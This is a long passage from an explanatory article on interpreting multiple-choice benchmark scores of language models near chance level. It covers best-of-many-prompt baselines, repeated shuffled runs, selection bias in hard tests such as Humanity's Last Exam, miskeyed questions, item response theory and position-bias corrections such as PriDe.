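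*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the internal computation of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. It measured how often a model gave a stronger "yes" to an altered run than to an unaltered one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored 50.07% over 11,216 pairs of runs, which was enough data for an equivalence test to put any true advantage over guessing below 0.15 points.

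This is about as firm as evidence of chance performance can get, yet the models did contain the information. In two of them, a simple classifier reading the internal activations detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. Another model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence in that answer separated altered from unaltered runs 64.7% of the time. An equivalence test can therefore settle whether a model's answers are at chance without settling what the model has stored.

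### The best of many prompts

The opposite error, mistaking a lucky score for knowledge, becomes likely when researchers try several prompts and report the best result. Guessing on a four-option test has an expected accuracy of 25%, but the best of ten guessed runs will usually score higher.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculate how much better. Let F(j) be the probability that one guesser gets at most j of n questions right, which follows from the binomial distribution. If t guessers work independently, the probability that all of them get at most j right is F(j) multiplied by itself t times. Subtracting the probability that all of them get at most j − 1 right leaves the probability that the best one gets exactly j. Averaging over every possible j gives the expected best accuracy:

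$$\text{expected best accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n} j\left[F(j)^t - F(j-1)^t\right].$$

With t = 1, the expected best score from guessing is the ordinary chance rate. With 100 two-option questions and ten tries, it is 57.5%, so if the best of ten prompts scores 57%, it has done no better than expected from guessing. The effect is much smaller on longer tests. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 tries for the expected best score to reach 57.5%.

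For the 200-question example, the formula gives an expected best score of just under 30% across ten prompts. The model's 28% is about what the best of four guessers would get. If the 28% was the best of ten prompts, the probability that guessing would do at least as well rises from 18% to about 87%, and the number of right answers needed for significance rises from 61 to 67.

Yauney and Mimno tested six language models of about seven billion parameters, compressed to make the setting harder, on 16 tasks with at most 200 questions each. The prompts contained one, two or four worked examples. For each combination of model, task and number of examples, the researchers tried up to 200 choices of examples and kept the best score. Of the 288 best scores, 255 were above the ordinary chance rate, but 56 of those 255 (22%) were no higher than the best score expected from one random guesser per choice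 of examples. Four tasks, including spotting logical fallacies and identifying languages, accounted for 44 of the 56.

The problem was smaller in published work that tried fewer prompts or used longer tests. Yauney and Mimno reanalysed two earlier studies and found that 3% to 10% of the results that beat the ordinary baseline failed to beat the stronger one.

The stronger baseline assumes independent guessers, but a model's answers to different prompts generally aren't independent. If all ten prompts lead to nearly the same answers, picking the best of the ten scores raises the score expected from guessing only slightly, and the baseline is too strict. So a score below it doesn't show that the model was guessing, for the same reason that a non-significant score doesn't.

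Holding out some questions avoids most of these difficulties. The researcher chooses the prompt on one part of the test and scores it once on the rest, where the ordinary chance rate applies again. Yauney and Mimno used such a split to compare the two baselines. They chose the best prompt on three-quarters of the questions, then used each baseline to predict whether that prompt would beat chance on the remaining quarter. The ordinary baseline was right slightly more often (82% of the time against 79%), largely because it nearly always predicted success and success was common. The stronger baseline gave fewer false positives, so beating it was better evidence of real ability.

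Trying many prompts is still good practice when the aim is to show that a model lacks some knowledge, because a single bad prompt could hide knowledge the model has. But splitting a short test leaves few questions for the final score. Holding back a quarter of GPQA Diamond for that score leaves about 50 questions, so the 95% interval around 25% extends about 12 points on each side.

### Asking the same questions again

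Repeating a test can help separate knowledge from guessing, because guesses change between runs while firmly known answers usually don't. Suppose two models each score 56 out of 200 on a four-option test. The first guessed on every question and was lucky. The second knew 8 answers and guessed on the other 192, for an expected total of 8 + 48 = 56. One run isn't enough to distinguish them, but giving both models the test five times, with the options shuffled each time, is nearly always enough. The probability of guessing a question correctly five times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so the first model should get about 0.2 questions right in all five runs, and the second about 8.2.

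Shuffling the answer options matters because a model can give the same answers on every run without knowing anything. If the order stays fixed, a model that always answers A gets the same questions right each time, about a quarter of them. Shuffling moves the right answers, so the model gets different questions right from run to run. The researcher should also match answers by their text rather than their letter.

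Repeated sampling can also separate knowledge from misconceptions, which a single score can't do. Over five shuffled runs, the first section's model with 15 known items and 45 misconceptions would choose the right option every time on about 15 of its 100 items and the same distractor every time on about 45. Its other answers would vary. A pure guesser would choose the same option all five times, right or wrong, on only about 0.4% of items.

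However, five runs of the same 200 questions are not equivalent to one run of 1,000 different questions. Repetition averages out the luck in the model's guesses but not the luck in which questions the test includes. If the model's answers are stable, repeat runs add almost no information.

In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) asked models each question many times with altered options. BioMistral, a small medical model, scored 38% in a single run on five-option questions from US medical licensing exams, but got only 11% of the questions right in all 26 versions. GPT-4o's score fell much less, from 85% to 73%. Some versions had only two or three options, which made guessing easier and raised BioMistral's average to 58%, compared with 43% on the ten versions that kept five options. When a score is near chance, it is better to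 keep the number of options fixed so that the chance rate stays the same across runs.

Cavalin and colleagues use the share of questions a model answers correctly every time as a proxy for real knowledge. They argue that a model must have a success rate above 99.99% on a question to be right ten times out of ten, but it needs that rate only to do so almost without fail. A model with a 90% success rate still gets ten in a row 35% of the time, so a perfect run doesn't prove certainty. The measure can also be too harsh, because a model that knows the answer may get one of 26 versions wrong when the wording is awkward, for example when "none of the above" replaces a distractor.

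A model can give the same answer consistently and still be wrong. Ku had each model answer every question five times, and reports that when frontier models missed a question, they typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. The figures for the larger question set suggest that this is too strong. GPT-5 missed about 28 of the 1,037 questions on its first try, and taking the majority of five answers corrected 18 of them, leaving about ten errors. The small models were less consistent, giving five identical answers on only 35% and 45% of questions. When Ku shuffled the options, 25% to 30% of the small models' answers changed between right and wrong, but their total scores barely changed because the gains nearly offset the losses.

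Stability therefore rules out luck, but the answer may still come from a cue in the options. Running the choices-only test on the stable items can show which answers depend on cues.

### Comparing distances above chance

Researchers often measure how much a model's knowledge has changed by comparing how far its scores are from the chance rate. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models with and without documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested the models on questions from WMDP, the larger benchmark from which WMDP-Bio Robust comes. Accuracy was 33.7% with the documents and 30.8% without them, which they report as a 33% relative reduction in accuracy above chance.

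The 33% measures the fall against the 25% chance rate. The unfiltered model was 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance, and the filtered one was 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above:

$$\text{relative reduction} = 1 - \frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

Measuring the fall relative to the chance rate is reasonable in principle. The raw score falls by only 8.6%, but a model that lost all the relevant knowledge and guessed would still score 25%, so the raw score could fall by at most 26%. Correcting for chance makes total loss a 100% fall.

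Chen and colleagues report both accuracies with an error of ±0.4 points but don't define it. It is unlikely to be the standard error over questions. At 33.7% accuracy, a standard error of 0.4 points would require 0.337 × 0.663/0.004², or about 14,000 questions, several times as many as WMDP contains. A 95% interval of ±0.4 points would require nearly four times as many as that. The error may instead describe variation between repeated runs on the same questions.

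If each ±0.4 is a standard error and the two are independent, their relative sizes combine to give the error of the ratio:

$$\frac{5.8}{8.7}\sqrt{\left(\frac{0.4}{5.8}\right)^2+\left(\frac{0.4}{8.7}\right)^2} \approx 0.055.$$

The reduction is then 33%, with a standard error of 5.5 points and a 95% interval of about 22% to 44%. The standard error is this large because the calculation divides by 8.7 rather than 33.7.

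The uncertainty is much larger if we treat the questions as a sample of everything the model might know about the subject. With 2,000 questions, for instance, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Treating the two scores as independent would give an interval from about 5% to 61%. The true interval should be narrower, because both models answered the same questions and probably do better on many of the same ones. Calculating how much narrower requires the results for each question, which is one reason Singh asks researchers to publish them.

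The choice of baseline matters even more. O'Brien and colleagues found that models shown only the answer options of WMDP's biology questions scored well above 25%. If the no-knowledge baseline for Anthropic's questions were 28%, the scores would be 5.7 and 2.8 points above it, and the reduction would be 1 − 2.8/5.7, or 51%, although the fall is still 2.9 points. With a baseline of 30.8%, the reduction would be 100%, and the filtered model would appear to have lost all the knowledge being tested.

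So the 33% could underestimate what filtering achieved. However, the 28% is only an illustration, and the two models may have different baselines. Exploiting the answer options can require knowledge of the subject, as on Ovcharov's legal exam, so filtering might have lowered the filtered model's baseline too. A careful comparison would subtract each model's own choices-only score.

Chance-corrected scores are most useful when the scores are far above the baseline and the formats differ. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a corrected score of 60% with four options and 67% with ten, and a 3-point error in the baseline changes these figures only slightly. Near the chance rate, the same error can make a relative fall of a third look like a fall of a half, so it is safer to report the absolute change first and give the baseline beside it. In Anthropic's case, the fall of 2.9 points corresponds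 to a drop from 11.6% to 7.7% of the items known, or about four questions in every hundred, if neither model had misconceptions and both guessed evenly on everything else.

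## Why the hardest questions are a biased sample

The intervals and equivalence tests in the last section assume that a test's questions are a fair sample of a subject. Many hard tests aren't, because their writers kept questions that models had failed. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 four-option questions. It knows 600 of the answers and guesses on the other 400, getting 100 of those right, so it scores 70%. A researcher then makes a new "hard" test from the 300 questions it got wrong. The model's original answers score 0% on this test. If the model guesses again, it should get about 75 right, or 25%.

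The 25% is accurate for those 300 questions, since the model knows none of the answers. But the model knows 60% of the subject, and the hard test leaves out everything it knows. Someone who saw only the hard test could easily conclude that the model had never learned the subject.

Known questions can also end up in the hard set if the model sometimes answers them wrong. Suppose it gets its 600 known questions right only 95% of the time. The hard set then has 330 questions, 30 of them known. On a second attempt, the model should get 28.5 of those 30 and 75 of the other 300 right, or 31% overall. This is regression to the mean, in which a bad result that was partly bad luck tends to be followed by a better one. The rise from 0% to 31% therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned anything.

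### Other models and the same mistakes

A different model could do much better on the 300 questions, or somewhat worse. Suppose it also knows 600 of the original 1,000. If its knowledge is unrelated to the first model's, it knows about 180 of the 300 and guesses a quarter of the other 120 correctly, which gives 70%, the same as on the full test. If it has learned the same 600 facts, it can only guess, and it scores 25%. So two equally knowledgeable models could score 25% and 70% on this test, just because it consists of questions that one of them got wrong.

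The second model can even score below 25%, if it is drawn to the same distractors. The first model chose a wrong option on every question in the set. Let s be the probability that the second model picks that same option when it guesses, and suppose it spreads its other guesses evenly over the remaining three options, one of which is right. Its expected accuracy when guessing is then

$$\frac{1-s}{3}.$$

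If the two models guess independently, s is 1/4 and the accuracy is 25%. If they agree half the time, accuracy falls to 16.7%. A model that agrees this often would have to know a tenth of the answers to reach 25%.

Language models guess alike. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models write four-option questions about concepts that don't exist, such as the "Peterson interaction" in physics, and mark one option as correct. The models then answered all the questions, with the options shuffled. Excluding refusals, they chose the marked option 54% of the time. This rose to 86% when the model writing the question had first written a paragraph about the invented concept, even though the answering model never saw that paragraph.

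Some of this agreement comes from cues in the options. In the questions based on a paragraph, the keyed option was often the longest, and the researchers themselves matched the key on 55% of a sample by guessing, though that is well below 86%. The experiment doesn't give a value for s, because it measures agreement with invented keys, not on real mistakes. It does show that when twelve models fail a question, their failures aren't twelve independent pieces of evidence about it.

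### How three hard tests chose their questions

GPQA's Diamond subset, described in the last section, favours questions that experts could answer and most skilled non-experts couldn't. It also includes some that one expert got wrong before recognising the mistake. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard page, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, lists accuracies on Diamond of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts with web access, but both figures come from a wider set of GPQA questions. The benchmark-tracking site LabIndex puts expert accuracy on Diamond itself at 81.3%. Selecting questions this way lowers non-experts' accuracy on Diamond, but it lowers a model's score only to the extent that models and non-experts find the same questions hard.

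Humanity's Last Exam selected on model failure. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 academics and other experts. About 24% are multiple choice with at least five options, and the rest need an exact short answer. Before submitting a question, its author had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. An exact-answer question had to defeat every model. A multiple-choice question had to defeat all but one, which allowed for a lucky guess. (Elsewhere the paper describes the multiple-choice rule as models doing worse on average than random guessing. The two versions agree for six models and five options, but not for four models, where one right answer is already 25%.)

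Even with the allowance for luck, this rule pushes scores below chance. Suppose six models guess independently on five-option questions. The probability that at most one of them is right is

$$0.8^6 + 6 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^5 \approx 0.66,$$

so about two-thirds of the questions pass. On those that pass, the models' average accuracy during screening was 10%, half the chance rate, although none of them guessed worse than chance. If they guessed again, they would average 20%.

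Question writers could also revise their questions and resubmit them. Phan and colleagues encouraged revisions, such as changing the number of options, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. They logged over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Retrying a question until models fail biases the score downward, the opposite of the bias from reporting the best of many prompts.

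The first scores were very low:

| Model | First score | Used in the screening? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | No |
| o1 | 8.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | No |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | No |

A model that guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score at most 0.24 × 20%, or 4.8%, and four of the eight models scored no higher. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design" and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) also attributes the contrast with other benchmarks to the screening. Grok 2 was not used in the screening but still scored 3.0%. It may make the same mistakes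 as the models that were used, or it may know less than the stronger models.

The screening also makes models look overconfident. Phan and colleagues asked each model how sure it was of its answers and found calibration errors of 73% to 89%, which they took as a sign that models make things up. But a model that is 90% confident on every question and right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated. If a test keeps only the questions it got wrong, the model will be 90% confident on those and right on none. Models not used in the screening had errors of 73% to 87%, so real overconfidence may well contribute, but we can't tell how much from the filtered questions.

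*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has a much weaker filter, and its first scores were high. It asks questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues tried each initial question four times on each of five models and kept it if any of the 20 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, a question that every model gets right 95% of the time would pass this filter 64% of the time. The filter therefore keeps questions that models only occasionally get wrong, as well as questions they can't answer.

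The final test has 544 questions in families of four. When Kelly and colleagues published it in November 2026, the best five of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. Each of the five succeeded at least once in every family, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related questions. For these models, a failure on the test is evidence more of unreliability than of a missing ability. Humanity's Last Exam may also include some questions that models usually answer correctly but happened to get wrong on the day of screening.

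### What later scores revealed

Newer models have since correctly answered many of the questions that older models got wrong. Claude Fable 5 had reached 55.5% on Humanity's Last Exam by August 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra had the best score on GPQA Diamond in October 2026, at 96.3%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page.

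These results show that many of the failed questions were sound and within reach of a language model. Broken questions therefore don't fully explain GPT-4o's 2.7% score. But the later scores don't show that GPT-4o had the answers stored and failed to retrieve them. Newer models were trained differently, and many reason at length before answering. They may also have seen the public questions during training.

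The later scores also don't measure how much graduate-level science GPT-4o knew, because the screening had removed any question it could answer reliably. Estimating its knowledge would require questions that nobody had screened against it.

### Wrong keys collect among the hard questions

A miskeyed question looks hard because a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong. Suppose 3% of the keys on a 1,000-question, four-option test are wrong, and a model has learned the answers to 95% of the questions and guesses on the rest. Of the 30 miskeyed questions, it has learned the answers to 28.5 and is marked wrong on all of them. It guesses on the other 1.5 and misses the keyed option on about 1.1. Of the 970 correctly keyed questions, it guesses on 48.5 and gets about 36.4 wrong. That makes 66 apparent errors, about 45% of them on miskeyed questions.

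This share is larger for better models. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of knowledge. The last column shows what the model would score on a hard test made from its apparent errors if it guessed again wherever it didn't know the answer.

| Model knows | Apparent errors | Share on miskeyed questions | Score on a hard test made from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 318 | 8% | 24% |
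| 80% | 174 | 16% | 22% |
| 95% | 66 | 45% | 14% |
| 99% | 37 | 80% | 5% |

In the 95% row, the model knows the true answer to 43% of the questions on the hard test but scores well below chance.

Screening questions against models concentrates answer-key errors in the same way. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts for Humanity's Last Exam had a wrong key, and that all of those passed because no model gave the keyed answer. These 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that passed. Experts then reviewed the questions, but Phan and colleagues didn't expect them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

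They later audited samples of 300 questions. After removing or revising questions with common faults, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. Disagreement doesn't always mean the answer key is wrong. In several cases a reviewer found a decisive source that others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, so a lone dissenter can be mistaken. Still, where expert disagreement is this common, a difference of a few points between two high scores may have little to do with knowledge.

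LabIndex reports an Epoch AI estimate that 5% to 10% of GPQA Diamond questions are invalid. A model that got every valid question right and guessed on the invalid ones would average 96.25% if 5% were invalid and 92.5% if 10% were. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% fits the 5% estimate better. However, an invalid question may still point towards the keyed option, and a model that had memorised the public key could score above either figure.

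Researchers sometimes look for wrong answer keys among the questions that every model fails. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed, and shows three of them. One refers to a figure that isn't in the dataset. In another, all the models choose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer is to check the pulse, and two of the options are cut off. In the third, a typographical error corrupted the keyed option. The paper recommends the 107 questions for review but doesn't call them confirmed errors, because no independent clinician had judged them.

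*From Small to Large* treats agreement among models on an answer that differs from the key as a sign that the question may be defective. This is a reasonable way to decide what to check first, but the invented physics questions show why it shouldn't be relied on, since models also agree where there is no fact to know. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, instead treats shared failure as evidence of a common limit on ability. Eight models failed 461 of its 2,876 questions (16%) in all three runs. More than half of its counting questions are in this group, which looks more like a weakness in counting than scattered mistakes in the key. Someone still has to check the questions, because the scores alone are consistent with both explanations.

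### Very hard questions barely separate weak models

Even a perfectly keyed question can be too hard to be useful. In the three-parameter model from the first section, which Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fit to about 100 language models, the probability of a right answer is

$$P = g + \frac{1-g}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. The parameter a sets how sharply the question separates people or models of different ability, and g, as before, is the floor for very weak test-takers. With a = 1 and g = 0.25, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time, and one that is a unit weaker succeeds 45% of the time, a gap of 17 points. On a question two units harder, the same two models would succeed 34% and 29% of the time, a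 gap of only five points for the same difference in ability.

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer locates a test-taker's ability. For the three-parameter model it is

$$I = \frac{a^2(P-g)^2(1-P)}{(1-g)^2P}.$$

A well-matched question has P = 0.625 and carries 0.150 units of information. A question two units too hard has P = 0.339 and carries only 0.028. Information adds up over questions, so it would take about 540 of the harder questions to measure ability as precisely as 100 well-matched ones. Lucky guesses cause much of this loss. If the model had to produce the answer, g would be close to zero and the harder question would carry 42% as much information as a well-matched one.

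A weak model's score on a very hard multiple-choice test is a poor measure of how weak it is. A model whose ability is three units below the questions' difficulty scores 29% and one five units below scores 25.5%, yet the first might do far better on easier questions.

These figures depend on estimates of a and b, and a is hard to estimate reliably. Dhar and colleagues found that it varied much more than difficulty did across translations of the same questions. They also used each version of the theory to pick the most informative half of the questions from a multilingual form of MMLU. The half picked by the simplest version, which estimates only difficulty, ranked models exactly as the full test did. With the full three-parameter formula, the rank correlation for new models was only 0.69. The formula explains well why very hard questions are uninformative, but it is less reliable for choosing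 individual questions.

A four-parameter version adds a ceiling, the highest success rate that even very strong models reach on a question, which could help identify defective questions. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted it to 12 models on 11 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. They found that estimated difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the strongest models had abilities well above 3.0, and concluded that even the hardest questions were too easy for those models. That conclusion may be premature, because the fit can account for a strong model's failures with a low ceiling instead of a high difficulty. If all 12 models miss a question, the data look the same whether the answer key is wrong or the question is too hard for all of them.

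### Testing frontier models on fresh questions

Hard questions are useful for studying the strongest models. If every leading model scores above 95% on ordinary questions, only hard ones can rank the models or show what they still can't do. Item response theory supports this, since a question that is two units too hard for a weak model may be well matched to a strong one. Screening questions against current models is an easy way to find hard ones.

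But the failures used to identify hard questions can't also be used to measure how often a model fails, which requires a fresh sample. The same experts could write new questions on the same topics and to the same standard, without trying them on any model, and then score each model once. In the example that opened this section, the model would get 70% on the fresh questions, compared with 0% on its original mistakes and 25% on a retest. Screening with a different model only partly solves the problem, because models share mistakes.

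If the fresh questions have to be hard, the researcher can set the difficulty by human judgement, for instance by keeping questions that specialists in neighbouring fields fail. A score near 25% on a large sample of these questions would be much better evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge, because nobody picked them for defeating models. Researchers can use the private questions that Phan and colleagues hold back from Humanity's Last Exam to check whether a model has memorised the public ones, but the private questions don't remove the bias if they passed the same screening.

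## Checking whether the model favours one answer position

Even on a fair sample of questions, a score of 25% is hard to interpret if the model favours some answer positions. Most of the calculations so far assume that a model without an answer picks each option equally often, but many models don't. On the legal exam that Ovcharov screened, when models saw the options without the questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose B 59% of the time and A 2% of the time. Mistral Large 3 chose D 43% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose each letter between 20% and 28% of the time.

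This tendency, called position bias, can come from a preference for a letter or for a place in the list. The two are easy to confuse because the letter B, for example, normally labels the second option.

### What position bias does to a score

If a model ignores what the options say, its expected score depends only on how often it picks each position and how often the right answer is there. Let q be the share of the model's answers at a position and g the share of right answers there. The content-blind score is

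$$\text{score} = \sum_{j} q_j\, g_j.$$

Suppose the right answers are at A, B, C and D on 20%, 25%, 30% and 25% of questions, and the model picks those letters 0%, 10%, 70% and 20% of the time. It scores

$$0 \times 0.20 + 0.10 \times 0.25 + 0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 28.5\%.$$

On 1,000 questions, a score of 28.5% is significantly above chance, even though the model ignored the questions' content. If 30% of the correct answers were at A and 20% at C instead, the same position bias would give a score of 21.5%. When correct answers are spread evenly across positions, any position bias gives exactly 25%, so balancing the key removes this error from the total score.

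Position bias can hide knowledge even when the key is balanced, however. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. With "heat" at A, the model picked A and was right. When the researchers moved "heat" to B, C and D, it still picked A. In those three orders, "heat" still got 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and the option at A got the rest. The model favoured "heat" over the other options, but its preference for A was stronger. On a test of such questions with a balanced key, it would always pick A and score 25%.

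Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, measured a similar effect on MMLU by putting the right answers only in positions that Claude 3 Haiku rarely picked. Its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. Some of that drop probably comes from fewer lucky guesses rather than from knowledge hidden by the bias, since the original order sometimes put the right answer where the model tended to guess.

### A preference for letters or for places

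Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate a preference for certain answer letters from a preference for certain positions in 20 models. They measured the bias by how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation across the four letters was 5.5 percentage points.

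They then shuffled the letters, so the options might be labelled B, D, A, C from top to bottom. The standard deviation across letters was still 5.1 points. When they removed the letters and had GPT-3.5 write out its chosen option, the figure fell to 1.0. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have preferred certain letters rather than positions.

In other models, removing the letters usually reduced the bias, but Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still had a marked preference for certain positions. Two Llama 2 models became slightly more biased on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that their preferences for certain letters and certain positions had partly cancelled each other out.

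Ovcharov, by contrast, concludes that the bias depends mainly on position. With the question hidden, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option 9.2% of the time when the labels were Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. But this test is weaker than shuffling the letters, because Cyrillic letters and digits also come in a familiar order. A model that avoids the first label of any sequence would give the same result. The labels also had some effect on how often Sonnet picked the last option, which ranged from 31% with digits to 48% with Cyrillic letters.

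Interpreting a score often doesn't require knowing whether the model prefers a letter or a position. If the labels stay in their usual order and the options rotate beneath them, each option appears equally often at every letter and in every position.

### How PriDe corrects for a preference

Asking a model to be fair doesn't reliably help. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias, the standard deviation on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the standard deviation only to 4.5.

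Their own correction, PriDe, works on the probabilities that a model gives the letters. It treats each one as the product of a prior preference for the letter and a belief about the option standing there:

$$P(\text{letter } i) \propto \text{prior}(i) \times \text{belief}(\text{option at } i).$$

PriDe estimates the prior on a few questions and divides it out of the rest:

1. Take a small sample of the test, such as 5% of the questions, and ask each one in every rotation of its options. With four options, that means four orders.
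2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every letter has held every option once, so the beliefs contribute the same amount to each letter's average. Any difference between letters comes from the prior.
3. Turn these averages back into probabilities that add up to 1, and average them over the sampled questions.
4. Ask each remaining question once. Divide each letter's probability by its prior and choose the letter with the highest result.

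Suppose the estimated prior is 70% for A and 10% for each other letter, and the right answer to a new question is B:

| Letter | Model's probability | Prior | Probability ÷ prior | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55.3% | 70% | 0.79 | 15% |
| B (right) | 28.9% | 10% | 2.89 | 55% |
| C | 7.9% | 10% | 0.79 | 15% |
| D | 7.9% | 10% | 0.79 | 15% |

The correction changes the answer from A to B. The method never uses the answer key, so whether B is correct has no effect on the change. Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed answers the model had little confidence in, and that the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two.

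PriDe needs few model calls when the option probabilities are available. On 200 four-option questions it takes 10 × 4 + 190 = 230 calls, compared with 800 for rotating the options in every question. But many commercial models return only text. For GPT-3.5, Zheng and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities from 100 sampled answers per prompt, which removes most of the reduction in calls. PriDe also applies the same average prior to every remaining question, so it can over- or under-correct when the model's position preference varies between questions.

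### Putting the right answer in each position

Ovcharov's test, in which the right answer takes each position in turn, needs only the model's choices. If the model ignores the content, the four accuracies are just its picking rates and add up to 100%. Here are two invented models:

| | Right answer at A | At B | At C | At D | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 100% | 25% |
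| Second model | 80% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 180% | 45% |

A model with no knowledge but a strong preference for A would produce the first model's results. The second model also favours A, but its accuracies add up to far more than 100%, so the content must have influenced its choices. Its average of 45% gives a chance-corrected score of 27%. If all the right answers had been at A, the two models would have looked much more alike, with scores of 70% and 80%.

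Real models can strongly favour one answer position and still use the content. In Ovcharov's choices-only test, which left out the questions, Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% when the right answer was at A and 65% when it was at D, and its accuracies for the four positions added up to 143%. A sum above 100% therefore shows that a model used the content, but not that it knew the subject.

A model's preference for one answer position can have little effect on its total score. In Zheng and colleagues' MMLU tests, where Llama-30B was shown the questions, it scored 68.2%, 54.1%, 50.1% and 41.2% with the right answers at A, B, C and D respectively. The average is 53.4%, almost the same as the 53.1% it scored with the options in their original order.

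A model may have some knowledge even if its four accuracies add up to about 100%. On questions like the one about the radiator, Phi-3-mini would score 100%, 0%, 0% and 0% across the four answer positions. A majority vote over the four rotations wouldn't reveal any knowledge, because each option would get one vote. Averaging the probabilities would, because "heat" gets a substantial probability in every order, while each of the other options gets a high probability mainly when it is at A. So it is worth checking the probabilities before concluding that the model has no knowledge.

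The sum is also subject to chance. Nova Pro's average of 27% on 400 questions had a 95% interval from 23.9% to 30.4%.

### Two factors in one bias score

Researchers often summarise position bias in one number, the standard deviation of the shares of answers that go to each letter. In October 2026, Ok and colleagues showed that this number mixes two separate things. If every question appears in all rotations, then

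$$\text{bias score} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}.$$

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters. The equation holds because, when the model chooses the same option in every order, its answer falls on each letter once and adds equally to every letter's total, so only the questions that flip can make the totals uneven.

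A model that flips on 80% of questions with a skew of 5 points has a bias score of 4 points, the same as a model that flips on 20% of questions with a skew of 20 points. The second model changes its answer less often, but its changes favour one position much more strongly.

The flip rate, like repeated shuffled runs, helps separate guesses from fixed answers. Someone guessing evenly among four options would flip on about 98% of questions, while a model with only firm knowledge and firm misconceptions would never flip.

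Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks and compared two corrections on questions with at least three options. PriDe reduced the skew by about a third but left the flip rate almost unchanged. The other method is to present each question with its options in one order and then in reverse, multiply each option's two probabilities and choose the option with the highest product. It removed about a third of the flips and also reduced the skew. The gap between the best and worst positions fell from 16.7 points to 9.6 with PriDe, 8.2 with the reversed order and 5.3 with both.

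When the model changed its answer less often across option orders, it didn't always get more questions right. The reversed-order method raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points. In nine out of ten of these new cases, the model settled on the option it had chosen most often before. A stable answer may therefore be a misconception that position bias had partly hidden.

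### Hard questions, long lists and reasoning models

Position bias tends to matter most when a model is unsure. Across Ok and colleagues' models and benchmarks, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). Within a typical test, a question that flipped had a smaller gap between its two most probable options than a stable question did in about 85% of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that PriDe mostly changes low-confidence answers.

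*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) tested five models with much longer lists of options. The task was to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among as many as 99 correct ones. For each of 30 faulty sentences, Lee and Son drew the other options at random 1,000 times. The table below shows the results with the harder distractors for three of the models. The last column shows how much more often a model chose one of the first ten options than the right answer was among them.

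| Model | Accuracy, 4 options | Accuracy, 100 options | Excess choice of the first ten, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 2 points |
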